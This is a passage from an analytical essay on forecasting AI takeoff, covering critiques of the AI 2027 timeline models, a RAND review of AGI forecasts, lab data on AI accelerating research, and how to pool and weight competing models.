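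The same small group chose the inputs for both models. The second model also included METR's time horizons among its gaps. Both models adjusted for AI speeding up research along the way, so a mistake in that adjustment would have moved both forecast dates in the same direction.

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection concerned the option, to which the authors gave substantial weight, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

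4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. The present state of AI, the best-measured input, has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. If the target is a horizon of 10,000 minutes, about a month of work, this curve reaches it in about 24 months from 60 minutes and about 34 months from one minute. An AI system with a horizon one-sixtieth as long would be less than ten months behind, whereas with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months it would be almost 27 months behind.

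Titotal also objected that the curve fitted past data poorly, and that the assumed speed-ups from AI implied slower past progress than METR had recorded. Lifland and his colleagues acknowledged some of the errors and revised the model, but defended the assumption that the doubling time of AI's time horizon should get shorter. They argued that if AI ever outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and it can't reach infinity with a constant doubling time. They also thought that a rough model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone.

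The argument about infinite horizons is a fair reason to expect the doublings to shorten eventually, but it doesn't establish when this should start, and it gives no particular support to the 10% figure. Later events support titotal's broader worry about structure. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these methods with a new model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than before. The group attributed most of the change to assuming smaller speed-ups before full automation. Largely the same people, using much of the same evidence, moved the date by years by changing how the loop worked.

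### Earlier dates from several methods

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument from agreement in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They conclude that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but add that all the methods have significant limitations.

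Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved much earlier. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI fell from about 50 years to about five. Question wording can move survey answers by ten to 15 years, but it can't explain a change between two surveys that used the same wording.

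It is much more doubtful that the methods are independent. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and everyone who answers surveys, trades on forecasting sites or builds models of AI progress saw it. They also read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues themselves write that Davidson's model and an earlier one by Ajeya Cotra are shaping expectations in research, industry and government. Some of the movement in surveys and markets may therefore be a response to the models' conclusions.

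For example, suppose someone gives AGI before 2040 a 20% chance, and each method's shift is three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. If the three shifts are independent, they multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 87%. If all three are reactions to the same evidence, the odds should only triple, which raises the probability to 43%.

RAND's claim is right in a weak sense. If only one survey had shifted, a fault in that survey would be a good explanation, and the shift elsewhere makes that less likely. The shared evidence is also real, since AI did improve faster than most people expected. But the shift is better read as several groups noticing the same news than as three confirmations. The shift also concerns dates, and a forecaster can move a date ten years earlier because steady progress has been faster, without expecting a jump.

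Another reason for modesty is that, according to the review, the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against and independent checks of its influential models. The review calls for scrutiny like that applied to climate models. Its authors had three language models draft most of the prose, then checked it themselves. They noticed no consistent bias in the errors, but said they had stayed alert to blind spots the language models might share.

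### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most relevant evidence on fidelity comes from the laboratories where the loop would start. Much of it points to rapid change. According to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change from chatbots that supplied short snippets to agents that write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite more of the company's figures. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in research, the AI's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

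OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. A company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog shows the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July. Willison guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

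But Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. This finding carries weight because Anthropic has access to the data, and it concerns the quantity that takeoff models are meant to predict. Lines of code and spending on agents are inputs to research, and they can grow enormously from a small base before results change much.

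Both sets of figures can be true. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project's time, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of the original time, so research is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. The pace can't double until AI also shortens other parts of the project, such as choosing experiments and waiting for their results.

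Staff estimates vary too. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure. Self-reports are also unreliable. In a METR experiment in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

But the absence of a doubling so far doesn't show that the loop is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. Suppose it is 1.1. After two cycles, an improvement contributes 1.21 times as much as it did at first, which is too small a change to detect in noisy data, but after ten cycles it contributes 2.6 times as much. The loop can therefore become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast without a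 self-amplifying loop, for instance because a company has bought many more chips.

Simple takeoff equations also miss what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", which results when AI helps with only some of the work. Cunningham and Shetty compare it to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. If a training process has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes the second 100 times as efficient without changing the first, total use falls from 1 to 0.505. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but further work on the second step would add almost nothing. The early gains would look like acceleration, and a model fitted to them would predict much more of it.

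Such a spurt could count as a capability jump even if no explosion followed. It could also be narrow, with progress accelerating in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but not in the abilities that most jobs require. This would look like takeoff on a software benchmark but might hardly show in figures for economic output.

The models represent the possibility of acceleration fairly well, but there is little reason to trust them on its timing, size or breadth. Modellers estimated the central parameters from years when people did nearly all the research, so they face the same problem as an oceanographer trying to predict how a current will change from measurements of only its present state.

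### Choosing a rule and weights

The disputes are largely about which mechanism is right, so a linear pool of outcomes suits these models better than any average of their parameters, but the pool's weights are hard to choose.

Suppose that four models from the same family each give a 60% chance of a jump once AI automates research, and one model with a strict compute bottleneck gives 5%. The pooled answer could be any of these:

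| Weights | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each model | 49% | 43% |
| Equal weight for each family | 33% | 22% |

Weighting by family seems fairer, given how much the four have in common. But it also raises the weight of the bottleneck model from 20% to 50%, and that model might be wrong. Track records could settle the question for weather models, but there are no completed takeoffs to score these models against. The figures in the table also depend on at least one of the five models describing the real process adequately, so a flaw common to all five would make every figure unreliable.

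### What a pool can still support

The best argument for pooling is that the alternatives are usually worse. A government that doesn't combine the models still has to decide how much to prepare, and it will probably rely on whichever model its advisers know or like best. Pooling at least stops one vivid scenario from crowding out the rest. On average, COVID-19 ensembles forecast more accurately than nearly all their member models, even though they failed in surges. The takeoff models are also small and open, so anyone can find out why they disagree, which is much harder with a climate model of a million lines of code.

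This case is convincing as long as the output is a range. A planner could reasonably say that, once AI automates research, the chance of a jump is between 22% and 49% according to the models she takes seriously, and that all of them might be wrong. Reporting only the 33% in the middle would hide that this figure depends on how she weights the models. For a high-stakes decision, the confidence approach that insurers can use for hurricanes would call for an even wider range.

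Conditional forecasts are also more defensible than a single probability. Most of the models support something close to the claim that rapid acceleration is likely if AI does all AI research and computing power is not a bottleneck. Engineers can then judge how much of the research AI can do, and chip analysts can judge the supply of computing power. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a different reason. An official who is given only a 20% chance of an event can't tell whether any policy would change that chance.

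Pooling models may be most useful for producing a list of things to measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, or when AI systems do more than half of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would help narrow the estimates of the models' inputs, which now range widely enough to put the loop on either side of the threshold.

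They also propose a cheap test of the bottleneck dispute. Laboratories could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose that doubling both would double progress. If doubling the researchers alone would raise it by 40% or 50%, automated researchers could achieve a great deal on existing chips. If it would raise progress by only 5%, a model without a compute bottleneck should lose most of its weight. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, and a randomised experiment with staff and computing power would be far better, though expensive. But before any acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, either could provide direct evidence on the assumption the models disagree about.
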